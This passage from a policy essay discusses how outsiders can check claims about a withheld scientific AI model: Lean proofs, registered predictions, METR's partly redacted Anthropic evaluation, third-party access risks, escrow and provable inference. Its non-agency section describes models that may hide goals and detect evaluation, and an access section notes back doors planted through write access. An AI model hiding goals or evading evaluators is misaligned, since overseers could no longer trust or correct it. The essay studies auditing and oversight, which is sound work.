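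A public register could limit this advantage without revealing the theories. The developer would deposit an encrypted copy of each withheld theory with an independent custodian, record its broad subject and the date in the register, and promise not to trade on it. Auditors could check how many theories the developer was holding and for how long. The recorded subject would have to be broad, such as "chemistry", to avoid creating an attention hazard.

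### Objections from scientific freedom

Many scientists would oppose any system for holding back discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) defends the tradition of testing cryptography by trying to break it, and argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) warns that restrictions the NSA is reportedly considering could leave both the public and the government more exposed.

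These are good arguments against stopping the research, but they support publication only where defenders can use what they learn. Cryptographers can replace a broken cipher, even if it takes years. But a theory about how a virus might evade the human immune system could help attackers long before it led to a vaccine, because the immune system can't be replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in the same paragraph where they explained that they would not publish their methods. These positions are consistent, since a company can look for flaws and still be careful about whom it tells.

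A further objection is that reviewers will withhold too much, because everyone will know if they approve a theory that contributes to an attack, but patients will never find out if they hold back one that would have led to a cure. Expiry dates and written reasons help, and so would requiring the panel to estimate the benefits lost from each delay as well as the harm avoided. The panel should also see only the small share of theories that raise the predicted risk, so that discoveries about galaxies or battery materials go straight to publication. Restrictions should bind only the developer. A university team that reaches the same theory independently has not agreed to them, and asking it to keep quiet would need a much stronger justification.

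Publishing only theories also limits scientific freedom, even if the developer publishes every one, because the developer chooses the questions. It may have good reasons to work on cancer and famous mathematical problems, but a scientist studying a rare crop disease in Uganda could wait for years. Observatories share scarce telescope time by letting astronomers apply for it. A developer could similarly reserve part of its computing power for questions from outside scientists, let an independent committee choose among them, and publish the answers under the same rules as its other theories. This would be slower than letting scientists query the model through an interface, and would suit long projects better than everyday work, in which each answer tends to raise another question.

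## Checking results when the model is withheld

Scientists who read a theory produced by a withheld model have to decide whether to believe it. They may also want to know how the model arrived at the theory, and whether the model is what its developer says it is. Outsiders need a different kind of access to answer each of these questions.

| Claim | What outsiders need | Do they need the model? |
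|---|---|---|
| The result is true | A proof, or data and new experiments | No |
| The model found it as described | Prompts, transcripts and training data | Only to repeat the search |
| Its probabilities are calibrated | Many predictions recorded before the outcomes are known | Only its answers |
| It is non-agentic | Training code and records, and preferably the weights | Yes |

### Whether the result is true

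Mathematical results are the easiest to check without access to the model. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a proof written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Anthropic and OpenAI also included Lean versions with the proofs they released in November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so readers need not trust the model or its developer.

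People still have to read the formal statement of the theorem, because if its definition of running time left out some steps, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to check which axioms the proof assumes. Doing both is usually far less work than following the whole proof.

According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is fairly fast, while checking is slower and more expensive in the life sciences. To test a theory of how a drug treats lung disease, another laboratory needs the original data, the analysis code and the means to run a new experiment.

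The new experiment matters because a model can try so many theories. If it compares 1,000 false theories with one set of patient records, and each has a 1% chance of fitting by luck, about ten will fit. If the developer publishes those ten with the records, anyone who repeats the analysis will get the same misleading results. Data from new patients would probably contradict all ten, since each again has only a 1% chance of fitting.

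Because none of this requires the model, a developer that withholds it has little excuse for also withholding the data behind a theory it publishes, unless the data are dangerous or private.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

A result can be true even if the account of its discovery is wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has repeated stretches of DNA that resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

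In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how AI agents surveyed genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion protein clusters. One family stood out because its genes came with an array of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long, though nobody yet knows what this system does.

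Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The team had studied the enzymes for four years, according to *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

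The argument is about credit and autonomy, and studying the enzymes cannot settle it. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and noticed the odd repeats. They also trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of what happened during the session, but little evidence of why the session began with reverse transcriptases. Yoon and colleagues chose those themselves, as a test case. Whether that choice counts as high-level direction is debatable, but it narrowed the search a great deal.

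An auditor could learn more by repeating the search, say 20 times, with the original prompts and the original model, since a newer Claude might have learned about the discovery from the news. If the agents found the family in 15 runs, it would be easier to believe that they had needed no extra help the first time, but if they found it only once, luck or unreported guidance would look more likely. Even 20 successes would not rule out a hint in the training data, so someone would also have to search those data for the Copenhagen work.

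That last search should be easier with a scientist AI. Contextualization attaches a source and date to most claims in the training data, so an auditor could look up who had claimed what before the discovery.

### How many predictions calibration takes

Outsiders can test calibration without seeing the weights, but they need a lot of answers. Suppose a Predictor gives each of many statements a 90% probability. If it is overconfident, perhaps only 80% of them will turn out true. The tester chooses a cut-off between 80% and 90% and fails the Predictor if the share of true statements is below it.

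| Predictions at 90% | Fail if at most this many are true | Chance of failing a calibrated Predictor | Chance of passing an overconfident one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 26% | 38% |
| 100 | 85 | 7% | 8% |
| 200 | 171 | 3% | 2% |

Ten predictions are almost useless. To bring both kinds of error down to about 5%, the tester needs roughly

n ≈ (1.645 × (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 133

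where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. That covers only the statements at 90%. Testing the whole range from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points would take over a thousand. The outcomes also have to be fairly independent, since one mistaken belief about a disease could spoil 50 predictions at once.

Recording predictions before the outcomes are known stops a developer from adjusting them later. The developer can put the predictions in a file, add a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish a hash of the file. When the outcomes are known, the developer releases the file, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A dishonest developer could register a hundred files and release only the best, so a public register should number every file, and the developer should have to release them all. Outsiders should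 choose the questions and count how often the system returns "no prediction", so that the developer can't pick easy questions or quietly drop hard ones.

Testers should also measure how informative the predictions are. If 10% of compounds work, a model that gives every compound a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a chemist choose which ones to test.

The guardrail relies on probabilities that nobody can test this way. To distinguish a risk of one in a million from two in a million with the same error rates, a tester would need about 16 million independent cases. The guardrail also compares the outcome if the system answers to the outcome if it does not, and only one of these ever occurs. A good record in chemistry or medicine is indirect evidence that its estimates of rare attacks can be trusted.

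### Why non-agency is hardest to check

A model could give calibrated answers to every test question and still have goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that goal-directed behaviour learned in training "may not even be detectable through the system's stated outputs". They also cite evidence that models are getting better at recognising when someone is evaluating them.

Consequence-invariant training is a safeguard that restricts how developers train the Predictor, so the Predictor's answers may not reveal a breach. For example, a developer might save 20 versions of a Predictor that score equally well on the training objective, try them all on a group of users, and keep the one the users like best. That version might pass every later test, even though the developer broke the rule by choosing it for its effects on people. An auditor would discover this only from records of how the developer chose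 the version.

Auditors would therefore need the code for the training objective and the updates, the training data, the rules for selecting those data, and logs of every run, including abandoned ones. They could test the logs by rerunning some of the training. Suppose the developer has divided training into 100 stretches, saved a copy of the weights after each, and broken the rules in five. If auditors rerun 20 stretches chosen at random, they have about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. For a 95% chance they must rerun 45, which costs nearly half as much as the original training. Few auditors could afford that for a model that cost billions of dollars. Reruns also would not expose the developer's choice among saved versions.

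A clean audit would show that the developer had followed the training rules in the safety theorem, but it would not prove that the Predictor has no goals. The theorem only bounds a probability, and it rests on other assumptions. Auditors should also examine the weights for signs of hidden goals, though nobody has a method that reliably finds them.

### What METR could and could not report

A developer can show its records to a few outsiders without publishing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff received equipment and workspace from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives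 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

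METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The commentator Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

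The public evidence does not fully support the conclusion. It centres on an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimates has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and is 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. A sceptic could fairly conclude from these figures that the acceleration is small. The hidden evidence may be enough to rebut that view, but METR itself says that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

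METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Telling readers whether findings depend on redacted material is useful because the answer varies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR reported that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

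Deep access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which outsiders could not do. The public version put the acceleration from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

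METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that was hard to interpret. This suggests that METR remained willing to disagree despite its close access. But Anthropic decides whom to admit and what to redact, and an evaluator that wants to return has some reason to be tactful.

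### Each evaluator is another way in

Every person who can inspect a model is someone an attacker can bribe, trick or hack. In the RUSI report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate these risks in an access–risk matrix. They rate a risk high if the attack would be much harder without a given kind of access, and medium if the access helps but is not the main route. These are some of the ratings most relevant to a scientist AI.

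| What the evaluator can do | Claim it helps to check | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from knowledge of how it works | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and see answers | Calibration | Medium | Low | Low |
| Read the weights and internal activity | Non-agency | High | Medium | High |
| Read the training data and methods | Non-agency, and how the model found a result | Not rated | High | High |

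The claims that are hardest to check from outside therefore need the riskiest access. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals riskier than permission to read them, because an attacker could use it to plant a back door. Auditors checking whether a model is non-agentic could do most of their work with read-only access.

Hurel and colleagues based their ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and they call the ratings indicative. Some of the threats remain hypothetical. Google funded the work. It develops advanced models and has an interest in how much access outsiders get.

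Model weights shared with approved researchers have leaked before. In 2023, the full weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave the model to approved researchers.

More evaluators find more problems, but each adds less than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each evaluator independently has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the weights. The first evaluator raises the chance of finding the flaw from 0 to 50%. The fourth raises it from 87.5% to about 94%, but adds nearly as much risk of a leak as the first. A developer could reasonably give two or three teams full access and let many others ask questions. It should pick teams with different methods, because teams with similar methods will probably miss the same things.

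Hurel and colleagues recommend many ordinary security measures, such as hardware login keys, recorded sessions and accounts that expire automatically. They also want developers to assess an evaluator's security before granting access. Small university groups might struggle to pass that assessment.

### Checking without handing over a copy

Evaluators can visit a secure room and test the model on machines that cannot export the weights. Staff inspect their notes before they leave. This would fit even the draft level 5 standard if the visitors passed the checks it requires for staff. It works less well if the developer can watch everything the evaluators do, because the developer could learn their test questions and train the next model to pass. A room run by a neutral institution would avoid that, but the developer would have to put a copy of the model there.

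Escrow is useful when a dispute may arise later. After a discovery, the developer gives an independent custodian an encrypted copy of the exact model, along with the prompts and the scaffold. As with query logs, unlocking it should require keys from both the developer and the custodian. An auditor could then repeat a disputed search years later. In a simpler version, the developer publishes a hash of the weights and keeps the only copy. This avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen, but the developer might lose or delete the file.

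These arrangements leave a gap. A developer could let auditors examine one model and then use another to answer the public's questions. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a cryptographic method, called FlashProve, that could close it:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights.
2. The model answers a question.
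3. The developer supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer.
4. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof.

An auditor who had examined the weights in a secure room could confirm that the commitment matched them. Users elsewhere would then know that their answers came from the model the auditor had seen.

The proofs are expensive. FlashProve, an open-source prototype, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary computation (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). If an answer normally costs one cent, proofs would cost at most about $190 for 200 registered predictions, and $700,000 to $950,000 a day for a service that gives a million answers a day.

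Random checks would be much cheaper. Suppose the developer secretly uses another model for 1% of its answers. If auditors pick 500 past answers at random and demand proofs, they have about a 99% chance of picking at least one answer from the other model, and the check would cost under $500. The developer would have to keep enough records to produce the proofs, which adds to the privacy problem with query logs.

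A proof of this kind shows which model answered, but not that the answer is true or that the model has no goals. A developer could still ask a question in 20 different ways and publish the answer it likes best, so the proof works best with questions registered in advance. Proving that training had followed the rules would require a proof that covers a vastly larger computation.

### The open-science objection

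Many scientists would say that none of this is an adequate substitute for publishing the model. Science corrects itself partly because anyone can look for mistakes, including rivals and students whom no developer would have invited. Chosen evaluators have limited time and see only what the developer agrees to show them. Everyone else has to trust their findings, and may then build on results that few people have been able to test.

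Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs built AlphaFold 3 to predict how proteins fit together with other molecules. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on the model without requiring the companies to share its code. Outsiders could use the model only through a website that limited the number of predictions and the choice of molecules, so drug researchers could not test it on most of their own compounds. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. In November 2024 Google DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and offered academics the weights on request. By then, other groups had begun to release their own versions based on the published description.

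The protesters had a good case, because readers could not properly test the paper's claims about the model's performance without freer use of the model. The later release also let academics study it while Google DeepMind kept some control over the weights. But AlphaFold 3 is a specialised tool, and a scientist AI that could answer questions about any subject would be much more dangerous to release.

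The best reply to the objection is that a developer can withhold the weights and still publish every proof, dataset and registered prediction behind its claims. Outsiders can then do most of the checking themselves. Medicine has long had a similar arrangement, in which researchers can often study patients' records under agreed conditions without making them public.

This reply works well for theorems, fairly well for calibration, and much less well for non-agency. If LawZero published early research versions of its Predictor, it could make non-agency easier to check by including the training code, so that anyone could look for faults in the method. Goals might still appear only in larger models, so outside auditors would also have to examine the full-scale Predictor.

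The danger of releasing a model does not justify every redaction. The reason Anthropic gave for its cuts to METR's report could describe a safety concern, a commercial one or both, and readers cannot tell which applied to which passage. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A less drastic option is to have an independent referee read each redacted passage and publish the reason for withholding it. Passages withheld only to protect a company's lead could then become public after a fixed time.

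Journals could also refuse to give credit for claims that nobody outside the company has checked. They could publish a withheld model's proof as soon as the proof checker Lean had verified it, but decline to print claims that the model worked unaided or had no goals until independent auditors had seen the records.
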